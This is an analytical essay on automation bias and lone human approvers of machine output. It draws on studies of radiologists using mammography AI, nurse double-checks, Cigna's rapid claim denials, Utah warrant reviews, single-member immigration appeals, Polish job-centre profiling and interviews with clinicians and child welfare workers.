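*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system, working alone, with the first radiologist on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers and the radiologist 43.7%. The AI's specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. If a radiologist who used to miss cancers starts deferring to such a system, her results may improve even though she has become less careful.

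### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Averages don't show what happens when the machine is wrong, so other researchers have introduced errors deliberately. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked radiologists of differing experience to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image, sometimes a wrong one, and presented it as the suggestion of an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the share of images that radiologists rated correctly.

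| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions could have raised the scores in the first column. Dratsch and colleagues did not compare either column with readings done without AI, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging noted.

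In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The additional misses look like omission errors.

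On images of 14 healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers were right 39% of the time with the marks and 21% without them, the reverse of what automation bias alone would predict. Perhaps the readers had become reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, when they all used the AI. That would lower both their sensitivity and their false alarms, and the missing marks would then explain only part of the drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The order of the sessions could also have contributed. Eye-tracking showed fewer fixations on the missed cancer cases with the AI (0.44 per second, compared with 0.47 without it), but this change was small relative to the fall in sensitivity.

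If the AI causes the fall, a second radiologist would protect women best by reading without it. Suppose each reader finds a missed cancer with the probabilities above, and the two readers' errors are independent.

| Who reads a cancer that the AI has missed | Chance that someone finds it |
|---|---|
| One reader with AI | 39% |
| Two readers, both with AI | 63% |
| Two readers, one with AI | 82% |
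| Two readers without AI | 92% |

Real pairs would do worse, because a cancer that is hard for one radiologist is often hard for another. The rows would probably stay in the same order. By this estimate, a colleague who sees the same AI output adds less than one who sees only the images.

These errors need not outweigh the benefits of AI. If the software raised detection by 5 percentage points for cancers it marked and lowered it by 32 points for those it missed, readers would still find more cancers overall as long as the software missed fewer than about 13% of them. Taib and colleagues deliberately made the AI wrong in 28 of 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so their result is compatible with the good outcomes in Sweden and Germany.

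Forming an opinion before seeing the advice seems to protect radiologists less than it protected the question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct assessment for it in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading. Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures, but they came in the last session, after the radiologists had seen the images twice. Half the examinations showed cancer, so the rates do not predict how often this happens in a clinic.

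Doctors can also defer to an AI after judging an image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* examined radiology residents who received wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still made a commission error by changing the patient's treatment plan to match the AI. The opposite mistake, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The treatment plans do not show whether the residents felt less responsible for the patient.

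Dratsch believes that feeling accountable for one's decisions can reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). His experiment compared levels of experience and did not vary accountability. In Liu and Wu's trial, declaring physicians fully responsible made no detectable difference.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals also have two nurses verify the patient and the dose before giving certain high-risk drugs. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that double-checking covers different practices. Some nurses check independently, while others do a "primed" check, in which the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer.

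Suppose a nurse draws up 3.5 millilitres of a drug for a child, and a second nurse checks the dose. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and calculates the volume herself before comparing results. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks, "3.5, right?", which gives the second nurse a number to confirm. If the first nurse has misread the prescription, the second has to catch the mistake after hearing the wrong volume given as the answer.

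A sole approver of machine work makes the same kind of primed check. She reads the letter before the bank records and learns from it which deposit to look at and what that deposit supposedly means. The old chain of four officials had the same weakness, because its three checks were all primed rather than independent.

A second nurse could miss far fewer errors if she calculates the dose independently than if she hears the first nurse's answer beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that the first nurse gets 2% of doses wrong. If the second nurse also errs 2% of the time, independently, an error goes unnoticed only when both reach the same wrong answer, so at most 0.04% of doses go wrong. If she instead hears the first nurse's answers and accepts half of the wrong ones, 1% of doses go wrong, at least 25 times as many, although every chart has two signatures in both cases.

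Evidence from hospitals does not yet show how much either version helps. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the review's studies had not defined or examined whether the second check was independent. If most of the second checks were primed, hospitals could learn little about independent checks from a disappointing average.

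Some findings support having a second nurse check medicines. An audit in public and private hospitals, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found lower odds of possible or probable harm from medication errors where staff had double-checked. The audit covered only recorded errors, so it could not count those that a second nurse prevented. Hospitals may also reserve double-checking for particular drugs, so the comparison could partly reflect which medicines the patients received.

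Nurses often skip the second check for practical reasons. The review on adherence lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low. A nurse can skip the check for any of these reasons without feeling that a colleague has relieved her of responsibility. A hospital that blames a skipped check on diffusion of responsibility might overlook a staff shortage.

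### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of high-volume approval. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds.

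Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's statements that "We literally click and submit" and that 50 cases took ten seconds. At the reported average of about 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for two months, a difference no doctor could have made up by feeling more responsible.

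The speed does not prove that the denials were wrong. Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. Billing codes record a patient's diagnosis and treatment, and a computer can reliably check in less than a second whether two codes match. But if that is the only check, the doctor's click adds no medical judgment, and a patient whose circumstances justify an unusual treatment needs someone to open the file.

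Appeals give a rough idea of how often reconsideration changes a decision. In 2023, the chair of a congressional committee noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for mostly older Americans) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure and won about 80% of those appeals, ProPublica later reported. Appeals therefore reversed about 16% of these refusals. The figure covers requests for approval in advance, not the claims that Cigna's doctors denied in batches. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal.

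Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, have sued the company in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Their complaint also cites the 1.2-second average. These allegations do not by themselves establish that the practice was unlawful or that any particular denial was wrong.

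Adding a second doctor would have done little for patients if that doctor had approved the same list at the same speed, also without opening a file. The second review would have added another 100 hours of work for Cigna.

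## Review by judges, lawyers and officials

Cigna's doctors clicked through lists a computer had compiled, so their speed could reflect trust in the machine, the large number of claims, or both. Records from Utah and the Board of Immigration Appeals show how a lone reviewer treats work other people have prepared. In Utah, one judge decides whether the police may carry out a search. At the Board, single members took over most of the appeals that three members used to decide together.

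### One judge and a police officer's account

American police usually need a warrant before searching a home or a phone. An officer swears to the facts in a written affidavit, and a judge decides whether they establish *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In 1948 Justice Robert Jackson of the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution requires a "neutral and detached magistrate" to draw the conclusions because an officer chasing criminals is too eager to be trusted to draw them. The suspect takes no part, so this safeguard depends on one judge's willingness to doubt a finished affidavit.

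De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. More than 3,200 officers wrote them and nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The system records the time between the judge opening an application and deciding on it. A judge who approves sends back a warrant that the system has mostly filled in, while a judge who refuses has to give a reason.

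| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Excluding withdrawn applications, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. The times in the table are upper limits because they include any interruptions after a judge opens an application, such as phone calls.

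Longer affidavits did not get noticeably longer reviews (the correlation between word count and review time was 0.07), although a relationship did appear once the researchers controlled for other factors. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. Among the applications that judges approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the median affidavit had 1,008 words and the median review took 43 seconds. An average adult reads about 170 words in that time. A judge who skimmed at 650 words a minute and looked only at the facts of the case, typically 438 words, could just about finish in 43 seconds.

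Some skimming is sensible, because much of an affidavit is standard wording, including a passage about the officer's experience that the system's users call the "Hero Statement", and a judge who has read hundreds knows where to look. But one judge took 46 seconds to approve a request for a night-time, no-knock search, though its justification contained nearly 2,700 words of dense fact. Another spent 39 seconds on an application in which the officer had filled in the wrong fields. The resulting warrant allowed the police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but named no person or address to identify which phone was meant.

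Drink-driving cases do not explain why approvals are so fast. These cases are highly repetitive, and urgent because the body breaks down alcohol, but excluding them raises the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. The electronic system does not seem to be the cause either. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which observers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

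The number of applications is a weaker excuse than it was at Cigna. In 2019 Utah's officers filed about 37 a day across eight judicial districts, each of which typically had one judge on call, so the average was fewer than five per judge. Spending ten minutes on each instead of three would have taken the average judge about half an hour more per day. Some nights in Salt Lake City were busier than average, and judges on call also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail. Still, most of them probably could have read more slowly if they had thought it worthwhile.

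A 98% approval rate might mean only that nearly all applications deserved approval, since probable cause is a low standard and officers learn what judges accept. The researchers had no independent measure of how many deserved it. They read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found several with very weak grounds. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under a car seat requested DNA samples from two people, with nothing to connect the gun to a need for DNA. Most of the others looked justified. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies.

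Utah's judges took more than twice as long to refuse an application as to approve one. In principle a refusal should be quicker, because one missing element is enough to reject an application while an approval requires all of them. Doubtful cases need more thought, and writing a reason takes time, but judges also seem, as the researchers suggest, to open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only if something looks odd. An approver who works this way will catch strange applications and miss those whose errors look ordinary, like a welfare letter that treats a repaid loan as income.

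#### Which judge is on duty

Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application while others approved less than 80%, and some took seven times as long as their colleagues. Police officers knew this, and several told the researchers that they had often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on shift.

A chain of officials would have made that tactic harder. Suppose three judges would approve 100%, 95% and 80% of applications. An officer who can wait for the first judge's shift would get every application approved. If all three judges had to agree, at most 80% would get through, provided that each judge kept to the same standard. The experiments on shared monitoring are a reason to doubt that they would. With a single approver, the strictness of the check depends on who that person is, and whoever prepares the work may be able to choose the approver.

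Former prosecutors took about two minutes longer than other judges to review a warrant application, and their odds of approving it were about 30% lower. The researchers had expected the opposite. They speculate that people who have submitted warrants and defended them against challenges review them differently. This would fit the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which only a warning about errors made people verify more, because former prosecutors may know what a bad warrant looks like. But this is a correlation, and lawyers who become judges after prosecuting may differ in other ways.

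Judges in Utah meet most of the conditions under which a sole approver should feel full responsibility. The officer who prepared the work has an interest in the result, and a refusal stops the search. Later courts offer limited protection, since prosecutors can often still use evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on it in good faith. The timestamps show that these conditions do not reliably produce a slow, thorough check. The timestamps do not measure how responsible the judges felt. In certain districts a prosecutor commonly reads the application first, so some judges also had help. There was no comparison group of applications reviewed by two or three judges, so several reviewers might have been even quicker.

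### From three board members to one

The Board of Immigration Appeals allows a comparison between several reviewers and one. The Board is part of the US Department of Justice and hears appeals against immigration judges' decisions, including refusals of asylum. For most of its history, three members decided each case.

Then the number of appeals nearly doubled, from 14,233 in fiscal year 1994 to 28,146 in 1998. The Department of Justice (1999) responded by letting one member confirm certain decisions without writing an opinion, provided the result was correct and any errors were harmless. Asylum cases stayed with panels. In 2002 the department extended single-member review to asylum appeals and made it "the dominant method", according to a Department of Justice (2002) fact sheet.

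The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted how asylum appeals ended before and after the change in March 2002. Decisions that favoured the asylum seeker fell from 21% to 10%. The GAO's yearly figures also include a category of "other" outcomes, such as appeals that the board dismissed because nobody had filed a brief. That category grew to 45% of decisions in 2001, so the third column below recalculates the favourable share without it.

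| Fiscal year | Favoured the asylum seeker | The same, without "other" outcomes | Confirmed without an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 29% | 32% | 0% |
| 1999 | 19% | 28% | 0% |
| 2000 | 25% | 31% | under 1% |
| 2001 | 16% | 29% | under 1% |
| 2002 | 8% | 11% | 45% |
| 2003 | 11% | 12% | 55% |
| 2004 | 8% | 10% | 45% |
| 2005 | 11% | 12% | 32% |
| 2006 | 14% | 15% | 23% |

In the third column, the favourable share stayed close to 30% for four years and then dropped to about 11% in the year single members took over. This removes most of the impression from the second column that the decline began before the reform, which would suggest an older cause.

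#### What else changed in 2002

The reform made several changes at once, and each could have lowered the favourable share by itself. The American Bar Association's immigration commission listed them in a critical paper published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). The department cut the board from 23 members to 11, and the commission calls it undisputed that the members who had to leave had been more favourable to immigrants than those who stayed. The board could also no longer examine the facts afresh and could correct only "clearly erroneous" findings, and deadlines became stricter.

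The dates only partly separate these causes. The final rule, which cut the board's membership, took effect on 25 September 2002, five days before the end of the fiscal year. The favourable share had already collapsed by then, so the departure of lenient members cannot explain the first drop unless many of them left early, though it could explain why the share stayed low. However, the department had announced its plans in February, and the commission suspects that members who feared for their jobs became more cautious. The narrower review of facts could also have contributed to the first drop, because the board adopted many of the new procedures that spring, before the final rule existed.

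Workload is harder to assess. The board completed 27,184 appeals of all kinds in 2001 and 46,555 in 2003. If three members read every appeal in 2001 and one member read each in 2003, total readings fell from about 81,600 to 46,600, but readings per member rose from roughly 3,500 to 4,200 because the board was shrinking. At 250 working days a year, 4,200 appeals come to about 17 a day, or less than half an hour each. The estimate is crude, because single members already handled some cases in 2001 and reading a case as one of three takes less time than being in charge of it. But it suggests that members gained little or no time per case when they no longer had to read their colleagues' appeals.

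#### Why three readers might differ from one

Simple majority voting would not produce the observed drop. If each member independently favoured the asylum seeker in 25% of cases, a three-member panel deciding by majority would favour the asylum seeker in only 3 × 0.25² − 2 × 0.25³ ≈ 16% of cases, so moving from three members to one would have helped asylum seekers.

The result is different if members discuss their cases and the one who finds a serious error can convince the others. Suppose a lone reader finds such an error in 10% of appeals. Three independent readers would find one in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. These figures are close to the actual rates after and before the reform, respectively. The match doesn't prove that colleagues made the difference, because the other changes could have produced the same numbers and real readers tend to notice the same errors. Colleagues could have mattered in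 this way only if they talked to each other and did not slacken much, unlike the pairs who monitored Cymek's simulated chemical plant.

If three readers did find more errors, losing them should have hurt people without a lawyer most, since nobody had pointed out the errors for them. The GAO's figures only partly support this. Among people who had asked for asylum as a defence against deportation, favourable decisions fell from 19% to 5% for those without representation and from 26% to 9% for those with it, so those without it lost proportionally more. Among people who had applied on their own initiative, favourable decisions fell from 10% to 7% without representation and from 23% to 13% with it, so those with representation lost more.

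Giza (2018), in *The Dangers of “Streamlining” Immigration*, reports that only 7% of single-member decisions between 2004 and 2006 favoured the immigrant, and the GAO also found single members less favourable than panels. But panels received many of the appeals most likely to succeed, because the 2002 rule let a single member pass a case to a panel if the immigration judge's decision plainly conflicted with the law or contained a clear factual error. Panels would therefore have favoured immigrants more often even if everyone had been equally careful, which makes comparing the two in the same years misleading.

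#### Confirming without giving reasons

The commission thought that the new procedure encouraged members to agree with the immigration judge. A member could confirm a deportation order with a short standard text, but a reversal took longer to write. Members also no longer had to check the judge's reasoning and only had to decide whether they agreed with the result. In Liu and Li's legal vignettes, readers held a reviewer with a similarly narrow task less responsible. The welfare office's "accept" button and Utah's warrant system are also biased toward agreement.

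The Department of Justice rejected the criticism, saying that every appeal received the time it needed and that a single member's decision could be quite detailed. The table shows that the share of asylum appeals members confirmed without an opinion fell from 55% in 2003 to 23% in 2006, so they were explaining their decisions far more often. The favourable share rose only from 12% to 15%, which was half the share under panels. Having to give reasons apparently did not bring back the old results, perhaps because someone who has already decided to confirm an order can usually find reasons for it. This is only a partial test, since the smaller board and the stricter rules were still in place.

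The lower favourable share does not prove that errors increased, because the panels may have been too generous. According to the commission, the share of board decisions that asylum seekers and other immigrants took to the federal courts rose from 5% in October 2001 to 15% a year later. Part of this increase occurred because more people lost. But if 75% of appellants lost before the change and 90% afterwards, the share of losers who went to court still rose from about 7% to 17%. Lawyers may have seen weaker decisions, or they may have found decisions without reasoning easier to attack. We would need to know how often the courts agreed with those lawyers to tell whether the single members made more mistakes.

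The board's backlog also matters to the people waiting. The average asylum appeal took almost 1,100 days in 2000 and 417 in 2006. Someone with a strong case may be better off getting a correct decision from one hurried reader after fourteen months than waiting three years for three careful readers.

### Officials who supply a machine's information

Officials in Poland's job centres acted at the start of the process, unlike the reviewers in both American examples, who came last and could refuse. From 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, an automated system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined which kinds of help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the system gave every entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total decided the profile.

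The clerk had met the person and could hear a full explanation, but the form had little room for it. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, notes that the question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open but allowed only 22 preset answers. The welfare office could have the same problem at an earlier step, where its approver would not notice it. If the software has no category for a repaid loan, the caseworker who hears about the brother must enter the money as something else, and the official who later reads the letter will find that it matches the file.

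The system put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help. In an official evaluation it cites, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

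So these officials did not trust the machine blindly. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, people who expected the aid to fail caught more of its errors, but they had a gauge to check and a button to press. A clerk's scepticism protects an unemployed person only if the clerk can easily act on it, and a clerk who thinks the whole system is useless has little reason to contest a single profile. The survey answers do not show how carefully clerks looked at individual results or how responsible they felt for them.

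People outside the job centres also had trouble correcting mistakes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Many complained under administrative law instead. Poland's human rights commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Court on largely formal grounds, arguing that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government eventually decided to scrap the tool. None of this required proof that a particular clerk had approved a particular wrong profile.

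### Two people and one match

For most high-risk systems, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act relies on overseers who know about automation bias. It requires at least two people to verify the result separately only for certain biometric identifications, where a system recognises a person by a feature such as the face.

The rule treats one informed person as an adequate check on most high-risk systems, but not on these identifications. Utah's warrants give some reason to doubt that one person is enough for the other systems. The judges there had legal duties, a named role and an applicant with an obvious interest in approval, yet many still approved warrants within a minute. Telling approvers about automation bias does not make refusing as easy as approving, or give them more to go on than the finished document.

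How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" is applied in practice. If two officials each look at the same pair of photographs, already captioned as a match by the system, they both start from the system's answer, like the nurse who hears "3.5, right?" before she looks at the syringe. In an independent check, each official would pick the person out of several similar faces without knowing which one the system had chosen. If they disagreed, they would need to talk, which may have been the most valuable thing that three board members did for asylum seekers.

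Where the exemptions for policing and asylum apply, an official may decide alone whether to accept the machine's match, even though a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

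## What approvers say in interviews and surveys

Utah's timestamps cannot show whether a decision weighed on the judge. To learn that, researchers have to ask approvers. They have mostly asked doctors, radiologists and social workers, and rarely judges.

If an interviewer simply asks the welfare official whether she is responsible for the letter she has just accepted, her answer could refer to any of three things. She is formally responsible because the office gave her the job of approving it. She feels responsible if the man's loss of income would trouble her. She was able to judge the case only if she had the bank records, the time to read them, some idea of how the software reached its conclusion and a real option of refusing. She can affirm any one of these and deny the other two, so the interviewer won't know which one she means.

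MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who separated legal and moral responsibility from a *sense* of responsibility, which involves thinking ahead about how one's actions may affect others. The article describes research on self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted responsibility when operating the vehicle, but their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

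*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people who report illegal online content with AI help, has participants rate several statements separately, including one about feeling responsible for the outcomes, one about "just following the AI suggestions" and one about being able to override those suggestions easily. A person could strongly agree with all three. Studies of professionals at work seldom measure these attitudes separately.

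### Radiologists and the second reader

*Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (Högberg, Larsson and Lång, 2023) reports a survey of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging from late 2021. Of the society's 105 members, 47 answered, most of them with more than ten years' experience. They rated how responsible various parties were for an assessment when AI reads images in addition to radiologists, and when it reads them alone. The table shows how many answered "to a high degree" or "to a somewhat high degree".

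| Responsible party | AI reads in addition to radiologists | AI reads alone |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 31 of 47 | 6 of 47 |
| The AI system | 18 of 47 | 23 of 47 |

Respondents assigned the radiologist almost no responsibility when no radiologist read the image, even though the second scenario allowed for one overseeing the system. They seem to have tied responsibility to having looked at the image. If so, a radiologist who approves an AI's reading after a glance is in an awkward position, because the hospital counts her as a reader but she may not.

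But the survey measured views on who is accountable, not how responsible anyone feels. Its first scenario also covers both one radiologist with AI and two radiologists with AI, so the answers cannot show the effect of losing the human colleague. Respondents gave only a preference about that change. When asked how they would like to use AI, 21 chose to replace one of the two readers with it and 14 chose to add it to both. Lack of time may explain part of the first group's choice, because 33 of the 45 who answered a question about workload at least sometimes struggled to find time for screening images. One respondent looked forward to a second reader that "never loses concentration", which suggests that this respondent did not expect to feel alone with the decision.

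Another respondent worried about dismissing an AI finding that later turns out to be cancer, and expected radiologists to be in that situation "all the time" because the software marks so much. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the software leaves a record of the warning she ignored, whereas if she wrongly agrees with it, the software has made the same mistake. This fear would make her feel more exposed without making her examine the image more carefully, and the easiest way to relieve it is to recall the patient for more tests.

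Nearly half of the respondents had never used AI in their work, so many were predicting their reactions. Surveys of readers who have used it tend to ask about trust or approval rather than responsibility. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 21 readers rated their trust in a system that had replaced the second reader, and 15 of them "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. In a mixed-methods study, *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 64.7% of radiologists supported AI as a companion reader, but only 29.4% thought it performed as well as a radiologist. In *AI in breast screening mammography*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2022) asked British readers how far they approved of AI replacing one of the two initial readers. Trusting a tool or approving of it doesn't show whether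 people feel responsible for what they sign with its help.

### Doctors with no senior to call

The best account of lacking a colleague comes from family doctors in training. Dreher, Sauer et al. (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainees in German general practices between March and June 2026 about their use of language models such as ChatGPT. The trainees chose to consult these tools, usually on their own devices and often after forming a first opinion, so their position differs from that of an official who receives a finished letter.

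| What trainees said | Number, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| The clinical decision stays with the physician | 14 |
| They use AI to confirm a view they have already formed | 9 |
| A broad field and a lack of colleagues nearby make AI more useful, and uncritical acceptance more tempting | 7 |
| Plausible answers can lead doctors to adopt them uncritically | 7 |

One trainee said that in a hospital "you just call the senior physician", whereas in a practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask the AI. Another described general practitioners as lone wolves and thought the temptation to accept an answer was considerably higher when there was no colleague to discuss it with. Some of these doctors got from the AI the reassurance a colleague would have given, whereas both predictions assume that a person working alone has only herself to rely on.

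Dreher and colleagues list which trainees made each statement. Of the seven who thought isolation made uncritical acceptance more tempting, five also said that the decision stays with the physician. These statements are consistent, since a physician can be tempted to accept an answer uncritically late on a busy afternoon and the decision is still theirs.

None of these studies compares how responsible sole approvers of machine work feel with how responsible members of a chain feel, and no other published survey appears to either. The trainee's comparison of hospital and practice is about the closest this research comes, but a doctor's memory of two workplaces is a poor substitute because the patients, the tasks and the doctor's own experience differed too.

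### Why doctors accept responsibility for what they cannot check

The same two statements appear in other medical interviews. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians said they remain accountable even when they do not fully control how an AI system works. Most participants in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, agreed that clinicians should bear the final responsibility. One doctor in that study mentioned signing the treatment orders, then asked how much of the blame for wrong advice falls on the developers.

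The doctor's question makes sense because doctors are formally responsible for every patient because of their position, but their ability to judge a recommendation depends on the case and on how much of the machine's reasoning they can see. A doctor can accept the general duty and still say that nobody could have checked a particular recommendation in the time available.

Doctors who accept final responsibility take on liability, but they also protect an authority they value, since whoever answers for a decision can insist on making it. In *Bridging perspectives*, most health professionals believed that they should remain responsible for final decisions, and gave their limited trust in AI as the reason. The AI experts in the same study mostly agreed that clinicians hold final responsibility, citing regulations. They had less to lose by saying so, because under this rule the clinician has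 to explain any software failure. Some of the experts did accept that unclear training about the software's proper use could shift responsibility back to developers.

Neither group's answer shows that the clinicians *feel* responsible. Participants in *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* came closest to distinguishing feeling responsible from being responsible. Most agreed that responsibility stays with the doctors and their team, but some worried that future doctors may feel less responsible for decisions they make with AI.

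### Deciding against one's own judgment

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have described in detail what happens when duty, feeling and judgment diverge. Since 2016 the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to assign a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child reported to the county's hotline will later enter foster care. A call screener recommends whether to investigate the family and a supervisor decides, so the software serves a short chain of officials rather than a sole approver.

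The supervisor's job changed when the tool was introduced, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned. Before the change, screeners collected information and supervisors made the decision. Afterwards, screeners made a recommendation, which the supervisor approved or changed. In a 2017 survey of 18 screeners, half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately, and 72% had occasionally seen a score that seemed wrong.

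Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, later interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. Two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half of observation, or about one every six and a half minutes. If a score is 18 or higher, the agency's rules require an investigation unless the supervisor uses an override procedure and writes down her reasons.

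Several workers believed they must not override the score too often, because an analytics team reviewed the numbers every month. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable. Some said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgment. In one account, a screener sees a high score on a mild allegation and asks, "do I have to assign this?" The supervisor helps her think it through, since nobody wants to be accused of not using the tool.

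These workers could often judge the case, and had done so. They had information the tool lacked, for example that a father with a criminal record was in jail and had no contact with the child, or that a series of reports came from parents fighting over custody. But they were not free to act on their judgment without repercussions. So someone can be able to judge a case and still not feel that the decision is their own. However, Kawakami and colleagues cite an analysis of the agency's records that found workers reliably overrode mistaken scores, so they did not always give in to the pressure.

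Workers understood the tool far less well than they understood the families. Most knew very little about how it calculated its scores, partly because its designers feared that staff who understood it would manipulate it. One screener compared relying on it to "religious faith". Another wanted it to feel collaborative instead of "telling me what to do". Although the procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to a case, workers sat close together and made up for some of their lack of understanding by discussing scores that puzzled them. A sole approver in a room of her own would rely on the tool without these discussions.

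### The weight and the formality

Some approvers say they take the final decision seriously. In Uppsala University's *Complex decisions require human skills* (2025), Swedish public officials told a researcher that an AI system cannot make complex decisions. The researcher reports that they feel responsible for their fellow human beings and want to weigh every factor the law makes relevant. A health worker in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI in three kinds of workplace, said "We make the final call" and described the AI as still trying to find its way in the background.

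In *From Tool to Agent*, the system made the important decision for the finance workers, who remained responsible for explaining it to customers. In the management cases, the AI's output became the default instruction, and workers organised their actions around it. These accounts, along with those of the Allegheny workers who followed a score they disagreed with, come closest to an approver saying that she has become a formality.

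Approvers can feel responsible for a decision and still defer to a score. The Allegheny workers who gave way to it worried about the families and about the caseworkers who had to investigate them. One supervisor had to justify to a caseworker an investigation she had thought unnecessary. She found this hard, and she could not show the caseworker the score that had led to it. Her discomfort is a form of felt responsibility, but it did not stop the investigation.

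### How far to believe the answers

Under professional norms, a doctor who tells an interviewer that the machine decides is admitting to bad practice, so even doctors who defer to it a great deal would commonly say that the decision remains with the physician. The way researchers ask can also encourage this answer. The prostate study acknowledges that its framing of responsibility may partly explain why participants assigned responsibility so firmly to the physician.

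Admissions that go against the norm deserve more weight. The Allegheny workers had little to gain by saying they had acted against their own judgment, and Kawakami and colleagues removed even the participants' code numbers from some sensitive quotations. Three of the 17 German trainees acknowledged that an AI's answer had put them at risk of being strongly influenced. The true number is probably higher, because doctors can only report the influence they notice.

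People also find deference easier to see in others. Four trainees thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more easily influenced. The colorectal cancer doctors worried about doctors of the future. In *Fault Lines* (2026), interviewees in the British public sector observed that public servants tend to rely on AI output without much reflection. These remarks may be accurate, but they are about other people, so they can't show how often the speakers themselves defer.

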